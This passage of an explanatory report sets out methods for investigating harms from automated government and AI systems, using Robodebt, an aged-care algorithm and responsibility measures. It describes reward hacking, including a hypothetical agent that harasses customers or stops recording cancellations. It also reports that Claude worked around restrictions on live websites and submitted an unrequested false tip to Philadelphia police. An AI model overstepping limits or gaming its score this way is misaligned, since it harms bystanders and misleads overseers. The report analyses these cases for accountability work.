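This account relies heavily on anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting themselves or their colleagues. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation's report in April. O'Connor found that the Pentagon had still not released any findings by late November. A UN fact-finding mission published its own findings in September. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, and rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. Deliberate targeting is compatible with the database error, because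 a crew that mistakes a school for a barracks will also aim at it on purpose.

Officials blamed the software in Southtown, while after Minab the people blaming AI were mostly outsiders, and President Trump said he did not think the United States had carried out the strike. But the effect could have been much the same if Congress and the press had spent the year asking about a chatbot instead of an old database entry and a smaller civilian-protection office. On the present evidence, AI contributed to the strike, but nobody has shown that it was misaligned.

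### Three ways to test a decision

When a system did make or shape the decisions, the simplest test is to compare them with the specification. An investigator takes a sample of cases, works out by hand what the instruction required in each, and counts the decisions that differ. In Northtown this would take an afternoon, because it is easy to see that March, July and November are not three months in a row. Michigan officials did something similar when they rechecked the findings of an automated system that had accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud.

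The sample should include people the system treated well. Complaints come from those who lost money, so investigators who look only at complaints can't tell a system that is too harsh from one that is erratic. Northtown's error, for example, could end support too early but never too late, which is a clue to its cause.

Comparing the system's output with its instruction works badly when the instruction is vague or when the system is a language model that weighs a long file as a whole, because nobody can say for certain what the right output was. Two other tests avoid this problem by comparing sets of decisions with each other.

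In a replay test, the investigator reruns old cases through the same system, changing only the instruction. If the decisions change a great deal, the instruction was responsible for them. In a substitution test, the investigator gives the original instruction and the same files to trained people. If their decisions are much the same as the system's, the system was applying the instruction as people would.

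### A thousand applications for heating grants

Suppose a county gives heating grants. The statute entitles any household to one if cold weather would endanger the health of somebody living there. The county uses a language model to read the applications and instructs it, in the prompt, to refuse any without a letter from a hospital specialist dated within the past three months. The statute does not mention letters. When newspapers find that the county is refusing most applicants, its officials say the AI was stricter than they had intended.

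An investigator draws 1,000 old files at random and runs them through the model twice, once with the county's prompt and once with only the text of the statute. Experienced clerks from another county then decide the same files under each instruction.

| | Refusals with the county's instruction | Refusals with only the statute |
|---|---|---|
| **The system** | 620 | 90 |
| **Trained clerks** | 600 | 80 |

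Without the county's instruction, the system's refusals fall from 620 to 90. When clerks follow the same instruction in place of the system, refusals fall only to 600. The instruction therefore caused the great majority of the refusals, and the officials' explanation fails.

Each test rules out an explanation that the other leaves open. The replay alone can't exclude the possibility that the model overreacted to a sensible instruction, but the clerks' 600 refusals do. The clerks' agreement alone might only mean that anyone would have refused these applications, but the model refused only 90 under the statute, so most were not hopeless. Having clerks apply the statute as well checks that the model isn't too generous without the county's instruction. If the clerks had refused 580 files under the statute, the county's demand for a letter would have added little to what the law required, and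 the model's 90 refusals would need explaining.

Totals can mislead, so the investigator also has to compare the decisions file by file. If the system refused 620 of 1,000 applications and clerks refused 600 of the same 1,000, they could still have disagreed about as many as 780. Suppose they both refused the same 590 applications, leaving 30 that only the system refused and 10 that only the clerks refused. If two teams of clerks disagree with each other about as often, the system is no more erratic than the clerks are.

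The 30 are still worth reading. If most of them contain a valid letter that somebody scanned upside down, the county has a malfunction as well as a bad instruction, and fixing the malfunction would not help the other 590 households.

The system would be at fault if it had refused about 620 files under either instruction, while clerks with the county's instruction refused only 95. The cause would be harder to identify if the county's prompt had said only "apply the criteria strictly", and the system refused 620 files with that sentence and 90 without it, while clerks who read the same sentence refused 95. The model would then have applied "strictly" much more harshly than the clerks did. The county may not have expected this, or it may have tried several phrases and kept the one that led to the most refusals, knowing that the words would look harmless in print. The tests can't distinguish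 these explanations, but the county's records of its own trials might.

The test results in the table show only that the instruction caused the refusals. They don't prove that the county had a hidden goal, because a junior official could have copied the demand for a specialist's letter from another scheme without thinking about it. The investigator then has to return to the documents that show who wrote the instruction and why.

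The clerks should not know how the system decided, or they may drift towards its answers. They should know that no real household will lose money. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments on cheating, people often declined to carry out dishonest requests, and a clerk who quietly ignores an unfair instruction would make the system look harsher than its instructions. The test is meant to find out what the instructions mean, so the clerks have to apply them even if they would refuse to at work.

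### Where the tests can fail

Vendors update their models often, sometimes without telling customers, so a replay in November may test a different system from the one that refused a grant in January. Running the old files with the old instruction first is a partial safeguard. If the system no longer reproduces most of its original decisions, the rest of the replay is weak evidence of what happened in January. Few people think of this before something goes wrong, but a deployer can avoid the problem by recording which version it used and requiring the vendor to keep a copy.

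Language models' decisions also vary at random, so a model may approve an application on one run and refuse it on the next. Running each file several times shows how large this variation is. In the heating example, repeated runs might give anything from 605 to 635 refusals, a small variation compared with a fall to 90. For a single family, however, the variation matters a good deal, because if the model refuses their application in six runs out of ten, nobody can say whether the original refusal was due to the instruction or to chance.

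Sampling adds uncertainty. If 1,000 files are drawn at random from a much larger caseload and the refusal rate is 62 per cent, the margin of error is about three percentage points in either direction. With 50 files, the margin is about 13 points, which is small enough to detect the effect of the county's instruction but too large to detect a small malfunction.

The system's logs may omit the documents it looked up, or the prompt that a vendor added ahead of the deployer's own. Someone may also have altered the logs. An AI agent's written account of its reasoning may not match what led it to act. An investigator should look for evidence that the deployer does not control, such as letters that households received, the vendor's records and old backups. For example, if a log shows that a claim was refused for a missing document, but the family has a receipt for that document, the log contains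 an error.

Outsiders often can't run these tests. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence about AI agents is split between the victim, who sees what an agent did but not which account was running it, and the company hosting the underlying model, which has logs tied to accounts but can't see what the agent did in the outside world. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, each company at first held only part of the evidence, and the source became clear only when their investigations connected.

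Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find the account behind an agent. An authorised body, such as a police force, places something distinctive where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference code in a reply to its message. It then asks the hosting company to search a short period of its logs for that code. A match identifies the account. The method needs the company's cooperation and does not cover people who run a model on their own machines. It also does not establish fault, since the account could belong to a fraudster or to a shopkeeper whose agent has gone wrong.

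Households in Northtown or Southtown don't need to trace an agent, because they know which town cut them off, but they don't have the specification. They can still pool their letters and check them against the published rule, and a few dozen clear errors would show that the town was not applying it. To find out whether the software or the officials had changed the rule, they would probably need a court, an auditor or a legislature with the power to demand the settings.

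### Kinds of departure and the traces they leave

If the tests show that a system did not follow its instruction, the investigator needs to know how it departed from it, because different failures raise different questions about the people involved.

A coding error makes software do something its programmer did not intend. Northtown's misread rule could be one, if a programmer forgot to check that the months were consecutive. Conventional software with such an error usually makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions occur, so an engineer can reproduce it and find the line responsible. The mistakes often begin on the day of a software release. There is also no reason to expect coding errors to favour the deployer, so if a dozen supposed errors all save the town money, an investigator should look at the change log again.

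A proxy is a measure that people use in place of something they care about but can't easily measure. Houston's school district, for example, used progress in test scores as a proxy for good teaching. The system may calculate a badly chosen proxy perfectly, so comparing its outputs with the written specification will find nothing wrong. The evidence is a gap between the system's measure and an independent one, such as what experienced observers see in the classroom, and this gap is usually there from the first day. Design documents may show who picked the proxy and whether anyone objected. Since a person chose it, the fault lies mainly in the specification.

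Reward hacking means that a system finds a way to score well without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. Chocron and colleagues imagine a company that instructs an agent to reduce the number of customers who cancel. The agent discovers that making people feel guilty keeps them from leaving, and its messages escalate into harassment. It does reduce cancellations, so the problem is mostly that the company's target left out how to treat customers. It would be a clearer case of reward hacking if the agent had stopped recording cancellations, because that would have improved its score without keeping any customers. The usual sign of reward hacking is a score that rises while independent results stay flat or get worse, often with a strange shortcut in the logs that no employee would have thought of.

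There is no sharp line between a bad proxy and reward hacking, because a system can only exploit a measure that was already imperfect. To assign fault, it helps to ask whether the measure would have worked if the system had done the task in the expected way. If so, the people in charge may have made a reasonable choice, and the next question is whether they watched for shortcuts. If they had already seen the system falsify records in a trial and deployed it anyway, the fact that it found the shortcut itself does little to excuse them.

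In goal misgeneralisation, the score was right but the system learned the wrong goal from it. In the *International AI Safety Report*'s example, the agent that went to the coin's old place had learned to reach a location, but its trainers wanted it to collect coins. Something similar could happen in a benefits office. Suppose most of the fraudulent claims in a system's training data were on paper because a criminal gang had posted them in bulk. The system learns to flag paper forms, and this works quite well for two years. Then the office's website breaks for a week, everyone applies on paper, and the system flags nearly every claim.

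A system with this problem performs well under familiar conditions, then fails suddenly when something changes that should not have mattered. An investigator can often reproduce the failure by submitting the same claim twice, once on paper and once online. Nobody chose to penalise paper forms, and the office's records would contain no such instruction. But its staff could have run the same check before the system went live, and they could certainly have noticed the flags during the week the website was down.

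### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Real departures from instructions seldom come with a full explanation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

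In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

No one had asked for the tip, so this was misalignment in the narrower sense. The cases where Claude worked around an existing restriction are even clearer examples. It is harder to say what kind of departure the tip was. The model might have filled in the form because it had learned to finish any task it starts, or because it mistook a real website for part of an exercise. Rerunning the test on a copy of the site, with and without explicitly telling the model that the site is real, would help distinguish between these explanations.

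The model's departure also doesn't fully explain what happened, because Anthropic had chosen to run its tests on the live internet. If Claude had submitted the same false tip on a copy of the police website, no detective would have had to deal with it. Live testing is defensible, since a model may behave differently on an imitation and a company that never tests in realistic conditions may learn about a problem from its customers. But those are reasons to run live tests under close watch. Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

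Anthropic both built and deployed the model, so it had no vendor or customer to share the blame with. It also published the incidents itself, which Southtown's officials did not do. The delay still needs a separate explanation, because nothing Claude did in July prevented anyone at the company from checking its logs that week.

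## Third step: find out who knew and who could have stopped it

Northtown's officials did not make their software misread the rule, but they are to blame for much of the harm if they left the complaints unopened. Once an investigator knows what the deployer asked for and what the system did, the inquiry turns to the people around it. Each person or body raises four questions:

1. What did they know?
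2. What could they have learned with reasonable effort?
3. What power did they have to stop or change the system?
4. What did they do after the first warning?

The person who knows about a fault and the person who can stop it may be different people in the same office. A clerk who opens Northtown's post may see within a week that the software is miscounting months, but have no authority to switch it off. The housing director could switch it off with a phone call, but may never read the post. If the clerk reports the problem and the director ignores her, she has done what she could. If the director had told staff to stop passing complaints to him, he chose not to know and can't use his ignorance as an excuse.

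Reasonable effort depends on how much is at stake and how hard it is to check. A housing director whose software is ending thousands of households' rent support can reasonably be expected to spend an hour reading twenty letters, though not to read source code. Some laws impose a duty to inquire, but whether someone made a reasonable effort matters even where no such law applies.

### When an error becomes a choice

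People who make an error do not know they are making it. After a warning they may still doubt that anything is wrong, but they know they ought to check. If they carry on without checking, they have chosen to risk the harm.

Suppose Northtown's software wrongly cuts off 500 households a month for eight months. At the end of the second month, a tenant writes that the town ended her support because of three scattered months, and she names them. Checking her claim and correcting the software would take a month. The first 1,500 households therefore lost their money through an error, perhaps a careless one, while the other 2,500 lost it because officials did not act on the letter.

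A letter complaining only that "the computer is unfair" would not set the same date, because the office could not have known from it what to check. A warning counts once it is specific enough to test and has reached someone who could act on it, or would have reached them if the office had not blocked it. The same complaint from thirty tenants, or a warning from the town's own lawyer, is harder to dismiss than a complaint from one angry tenant, who may be mistaken.

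Officials seldom write down that they have decided to ignore something, but stamped letters, legal advice and meeting minutes can help establish when they made that decision. A pause can also help, because officials who stop a system and then restart it have had to consider whether to continue using it.

### How Robodebt charged people for debts they did not owe

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good case for these questions because two official inquiries have examined who knew what. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpayments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy. The broadcaster SBS reported that the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people.

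The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the simple arithmetic the software did. The software took a person's annual earnings from tax records, divided them by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that their report was right, and demanded money back if they could not.

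Mia, an invented casual worker, packs fruit for half the year and earns $2,000 a fortnight. She claims no benefits in that time. When the season ends, she earns nothing for 13 fortnights, reports this truthfully and receives $500 a fortnight in unemployment benefit. For simplicity, this example assumes that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $100 that a person earns in a fortnight. Mia earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

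| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid each fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Averaging would have done no harm if Mia had earned the same amount every fortnight. It fails for people with irregular work, including many people on benefits.

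Mia could clear herself with payslips, but the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, and the packing shed might have closed since. Some internal legal advice assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission into the scheme later called this "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

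### Who had been warned, and when

Human Services outlined the scheme in June 2014 in a minute that did not identify the law as an obstacle, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Social Services heard about the plan in October and sought legal advice. In November its lawyers advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation". A former director there told the Royal Commission that the advice was "black and white", SBS reported. Social Services therefore knew of the legal problem while Human Services was developing the scheme, but the Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed the advice on at the time.

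On 12 February 2015 Human Services sent a proposal to Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Royal Commission read the proposal as recognising that averaging would require new legislation and would probably misstate people's fortnightly income. The proposal linked averaging to 866,857 planned checks on recipients and savings of about $1 billion. Morrison authorised further work on 20 February. On 25 March a Cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a paper that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

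By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve it, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies, investigated. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department restarted it.

People also challenged their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many of the tribunal's decisions struck down the use of averaging. The government did not appeal, although an appeal could have settled the law for everyone. It was able to cancel the debts of people who won and keep averaging everyone else's income. It stopped the practice in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised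 that parts of it did not comply with the legislation.

The error became a choice at different times for different people. For those in Social Services who read the legal advice, it was November 2014. For Human Services, it was February 2015 at the latest, if the Royal Commission read the proposal correctly. Somebody who joined Human Services in May 2017 could honestly have relied on the Ombudsman's conclusion, at least until they learned of the tribunal's decisions. But that conclusion was no excuse for anyone who knew that officials had misled the Ombudsman to get it.

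### What the inquiries found about six people

The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In a confidential chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in 2024 to take no action. It reopened the matter after its inspector found that the anti-corruption commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy then held 35 days of private hearings. The results appeared in 2026.

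| Person and role at the time | Royal Commission's finding, 2023 | Anti-corruption finding, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager at Human Services | Helped to word the Cabinet paper, knowing that it left out averaging and the legal problem | Corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, senior official at Social Services | Knowingly engaged in conduct that was meant to mislead the Ombudsman in 2017, or had that effect | Corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
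| Catherine Halbert, senior official at Social Services | The same finding as for Wilson | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services | Dishonestly held back advice in 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and overstated the case for it in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Was knowingly involved in misleading the Cabinet committee, and acted in 2017 to keep the legal problem from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
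| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Had been warned that averaging was contrary to the law, and took no step to ensure that officials prepared the legislation | No corrupt conduct |

The Royal Commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed partly because they had different tasks. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined only whether these people's conduct at particular times was seriously corrupt, so its clearance of four of them doesn't settle whether they were careful enough. But it also heard further evidence, and anyone who repeats the Royal Commission's findings about the four should add that the later inquiry cleared them of corruption. Morrison has rejected the Royal Commission's findings against him.

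Both findings of corruption concern misleading colleagues or an overseer. In Wilson's case, the Royal Commission found that she did not mention the 2014 advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff. Social Services later sent them the advice and said the plan had changed since then. The plan had not changed, and the Royal Commission found that Wilson knew this. Concealment is useful evidence because people seldom hide a warning they have not understood.

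The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Prosecutors cannot use key admissions from its investigation in a criminal trial, and the Commission judged the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The Federal Court had taken a milder view in 2021, when it approved a settlement that gave victims A$112 million on top of their refunds. The judge, Bernard Murphy, thought the material before him suggested a huge blunder more than deliberate wrongdoing. But he said the government could have avoided much of the suffering by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them. The Royal Commission then published internal records that the victims had not seen when they settled. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million.

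### Why "computer error" is the wrong description

Officials designed the software to average people's incomes, although the scheme's nickname suggests that a robot was at fault. A clerk doing the same calculation by hand would have charged Mia the same $5,850. If the department had entered her real earnings for each fortnight, the same computer would have calculated that she owed nothing. People made the error when they decided to treat an average as proof, before the software sent its first letter.

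Automation let officials run hundreds of thousands of checks more cheaply than clerks could have. It also removed the staff who might have noticed that a fruit picker's debt made no sense. Both effects resulted from how officials chose to use the software.

Robodebt does not fit neatly into one of the table's four kinds of case. Ministers openly wanted to recover overpayments and save money, which they could defend, but they could not have openly defended charging people for debts that the law did not recognise. Holmes's preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings", and little interest in whether the scheme was legal. Some of those involved may therefore have been indifferent to the legal problem without setting out to hide it, and an investigator has to say who was indifferent and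 who set out to hide it.

### People who absorb the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people in automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little control over. This protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they'd had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude because the autopilot normally flew the plane there.

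Agency laundering is when officials blame a machine for their own choice, while in a moral crumple zone the blame falls on whichever worker was closest to the machine. An organisation can benefit from both by telling a claimant that the algorithm set her payment and telling a reporter that a staff member approved it.

Rules that require a human to review an algorithm's decisions can create such a worker. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Polish job centres, for instance, used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different help. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

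Review can work, however. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect saw risk scores, some of which were wrong because of a technical fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about each family and were allowed to disagree with the score.

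### Testing whether a reviewer really decided

A signature, like the one on the letters that cancelled US humanities grants, shows that a person could have made the decision, but not that they did. Four other kinds of evidence are more informative.

Time per case is usually the easiest figure to get. A reviewer who approves 400 files in a seven-hour day averages 63 seconds on each. If reading a file takes ten minutes, that reviewer has not read most of them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical file in that time, but Cigna disputed the account.

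The rate of overrides is harder to interpret. A reviewer who changes one decision in a hundred may be approving nearly everything without checking, or the system may be right the other 99 times. An auditor can find out by adding twenty files with obvious errors to the reviewer's queue. The number the reviewer catches shows whether they are paying attention, whatever their usual override rate.

Reviewers also need to see the reasons for a decision, because the words "high risk" alone give them nothing specific to dispute. If they know that the score is based on a missed appointment, for example, they can check whether the person was in hospital that day.

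Penalties for disagreeing can make the other conditions useless. Few employers would openly punish an override, but they may count overrides in performance reviews or require a written reason only for disagreeing. Investigators should ask whether anyone remembers an override and, if so, what happened to the last person who made one.

### The aged-care tool that assessors cannot overrule

Australia is now having a similar argument about home care for older people. Under rules that took effect on 1 November 2025, an assessor enters information about a person's health and daily life into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns a classification, which for ongoing support is one of eight funding levels, according to the trade publication HelloCare (2025). A second person, the assessment delegate, approves the result. The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, told parliament that the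 system contains no artificial intelligence (AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*).

HelloCare reports that guidance from May 2025 had let assessors adjust the tool's results. The day before the new rules began, the government withdrew most of that freedom. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes talking points telling assessment organisations that assessors could override the algorithm only to recommend certain short-term programmes or residential care. For ongoing help at home, they had to accept its result.

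Officials foresaw the objection and prepared an answer to a question that begins, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and goes on to ask how anyone will know that the algorithm is right. Their answer was that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments and that assessors still used their judgement when filling in the tool. But Taylor Fry, the consultants who had reviewed the data from those assessments, had said that their task did not include examining whether the system worked well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that there was also no consultation on the final algorithm.

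In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Rae defended the process by saying that after the automated step a second human being "has to sign off". That person does sign off, but has little power to change the result. My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) tells delegates that they may send an assessment back once for the assessor to review the answers, and that they must not choose a higher or lower level of ongoing support, although the screen still has a button for editing the classification.

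Assessments do not seem to be rushed, since an official told senators that assessing a client with complex needs can take up to three hours (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*). But no overrides are permitted for ongoing support levels, and the published rules omit part of the algorithm's formula. The department also planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with assessment organisations when managing their contracts, although it promised a "supportive and educational approach". On this evidence, delegates check the information that goes into the decision but do not decide the level of support.

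Assessors may still get the blame for the tool's mistakes. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* accuses the department of forbidding assessors to correct these mistakes and then holding them responsible. Weisenberger (2026), in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*, quotes the president of the Australian and New Zealand psychiatrists' college, who warned against expecting clinicians to answer for "systems over which they have limited control". Kathy Eagar, an aged-care researcher, told a Senate inquiry that a one-point difference in score could separate a level worth about $41,000 from one worth about $80,000.

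The government has a reasonable case for the tool. Applying the same rules to everyone stops a person's funding from depending on which assessor visits, and Rae said typical waits for an assessment had fallen to under a month, from ten months at worst. Rae also said only half a per cent of people sought a review after 260,000 assessments. That is weaker evidence, because some frail people will not have the energy to appeal and others may assume appealing is useless. Weisenberger said 13 per cent of the reviews completed so far had changed the result.

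The tool also differs from Robodebt because legislation authorises it. The government decided to remove the override, as officials have told senators. No one has shown that the algorithm is often wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, but did not test whether the system's results were clinically correct (EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026)).

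The Ombudsman found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to provide plain-language explanations, offer a way to seek review, and publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body audit such decisions. The department had published information about the algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

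The government can no longer say it wasn't warned. In July 2026, when the Senate was close to voting on a bill to restore human discretion, Rae accepted that the tool did not capture some people's needs and promised that difficult cases could go to the head of the department. The Ombudsman then recommended letting delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm.

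The government expects its narrower review route to open in January 2027. When an interviewer asked whether people already assessed could use it, Rae said they should be reassessed. Until then, older people whose needs the tool does not capture will go without support because of a problem the minister acknowledged in July.

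## Fourth step: divide the fault among those who contributed

If an older Australian gets the wrong funding level for home care, the minister, the department, the assessor and the delegate can each name someone else who contributed to the error.

Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People often respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) finds both responses unsatisfactory. A leader can "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. If only the organisation is to blame, its members are either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did.

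In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, which separate teams write in pieces and which depends on other people's programs and machines. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends the list for systems that learn from data. Different people may choose the data, define the task, pick the best of many trial versions and monitor the system in use. They may also start from a model that another company trained, which many other people helped make. But Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through all these contributors as a solvable technical problem.

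### Why shares of fault need not add up to one

Finding more fault with the vendor does not leave less for the agency. Suppose Northtown's housing director ignores a detailed letter of complaint, and an inquiry later learns that his deputy read a copy and ignored it too. The director's conduct is no better than it was before anyone knew about the deputy. If his fault shrank with every colleague who joined in, he could reduce it by involving more of them. Compensation does have a roughly fixed total, because a household that lost £4,000 should get £4,000 back, whoever pays. The more of that the vendor pays, the less the agency has to.

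Thompson rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" for a similar reason. The excuse is often true in a large organisation, since officials are easy to replace. But if it clears one official, it also clears the replacement, who could say the same about the next person. Nobody would be responsible for something that several people were willing to do.

The faults can also seem too small for the harm. Thompson argues that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, investigators could blame everyone who made a mistake and still find the damage out of proportion to the combined mistakes. Part of the remedy is to ask who designed the organisation badly, or left it unchanged once its defects were visible, and to name people to watch for such defects in future.

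Another part of this step is to describe the outcome narrowly. Perhaps nobody is responsible for all the environmental harm from an oil spill, but somebody is probably responsible for skipping the usual safety precautions at the well.

### Counting how much depended on each party

The usual test of whether somebody caused an outcome is whether it would have happened without them. This test fails when an outcome has more support than it needs. If eleven people all vote for Mr B, he would still have won if any one of them had voted differently, so by this test nobody caused his victory.

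*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, offers a measure that avoids the problem. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular party. That party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if it did not help to cause the outcome.

In the 11–0 vote, five voters would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, and then any remaining supporter of Mr B could reverse the result. So k is 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the vote was 6–5, k is 0, and each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. The responsibilities add up to nearly two in the first vote and to six in the second.

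The same counting works for a chain of officials. Suppose a minister orders savings on rent support, an agency writes a rule to achieve them, a vendor supplies software that applies the rule, and a caseworker approves each cut. A family entitled to support loses it. If any one of the four had refused, the family would have kept its money, so each has a responsibility of 1.

Now suppose the agency runs software from two vendors and treats a flag from either as enough. Both products flag this family. Three caseworkers then read the file. The cut goes ahead unless all three object, and none does.

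| Party | Other changes needed (k) | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | None | 1 |
| Agency | None | 1 |
| Each of the two vendors | 1: the other product does not flag the family | 1/2 |
| Each of the three caseworkers | 2: both colleagues object | 1/3 |

The numbers show where a refusal would have worked. Either the minister or the agency could have saved the family by refusing alone, but a caseworker's objection would have achieved nothing unless both her colleagues objected too. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure.

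As a measure of fault, it is odd because each person's responsibility shrinks when more people do the same thing. If the agency added twenty more caseworkers under the same rule, and they all approved the cut, each one's responsibility would fall to 1/23, though nobody would have behaved any better. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American law on civil wrongs sometimes applies a standard principle under which a wrongdoer's responsibility does not decrease because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

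The result can also depend on how somebody models the events. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Billy's responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1 if the model allows for Billy throwing and missing, and 1/2 if it assumes his aim is perfect.

A vendor that supplies harmful software while a rival is ready to supply the same thing is in Suzy's position. On this measure, it can argue that its responsibility is 1/2 but not 0, so the defense that someone else would have supplied the software can at most halve its responsibility. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers it an advantage that people using the definition have to argue about which model better describes the world, since they already argue about that in court.

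### What each party believed

Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is a party's expected responsibility given its beliefs before it acted. They work out the party's responsibility in each situation it thought possible, then average the results, weighting each by how likely the party thought that situation was.

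Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each marksman had a one-in-ten chance of firing the fatal shot, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Ignorance can reduce blame to zero. If a doctor causes a patient's death with a drug, without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, the doctor's responsibility is 1 and the blame is 0. A lawyer could reply that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern allow for this by calculating blame from what the doctor should have believed, which makes the doctor's blame high.

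In the original chain, with one vendor and one caseworker, all four parties had a responsibility of 1, so each party's blame equals the probability it assigned to the family being entitled to the support they lost. The figures below are invented.

| Party | Blame, from what it believed | Blame, from what it should have known | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | 0.1 | 0.5 | Did not read a legal memo that put the risk at one in two |
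| Agency | 0.9 | 0.9 | None: its own trial had shown that nine cuts in ten would be wrong |
| Vendor | 0.2 | 0.7 | Assumed that staff would check every flag, though the contract ruled this out |
| Caseworker | 0.05 | 1 | Did not open the payslips in the file |

The caseworker's two figures are the furthest apart, and the choice between them depends on whether she had time to open the payslips. If she had about a minute for each file, the lower figure is fairer, and whoever set the quota is to blame for her ignorance.

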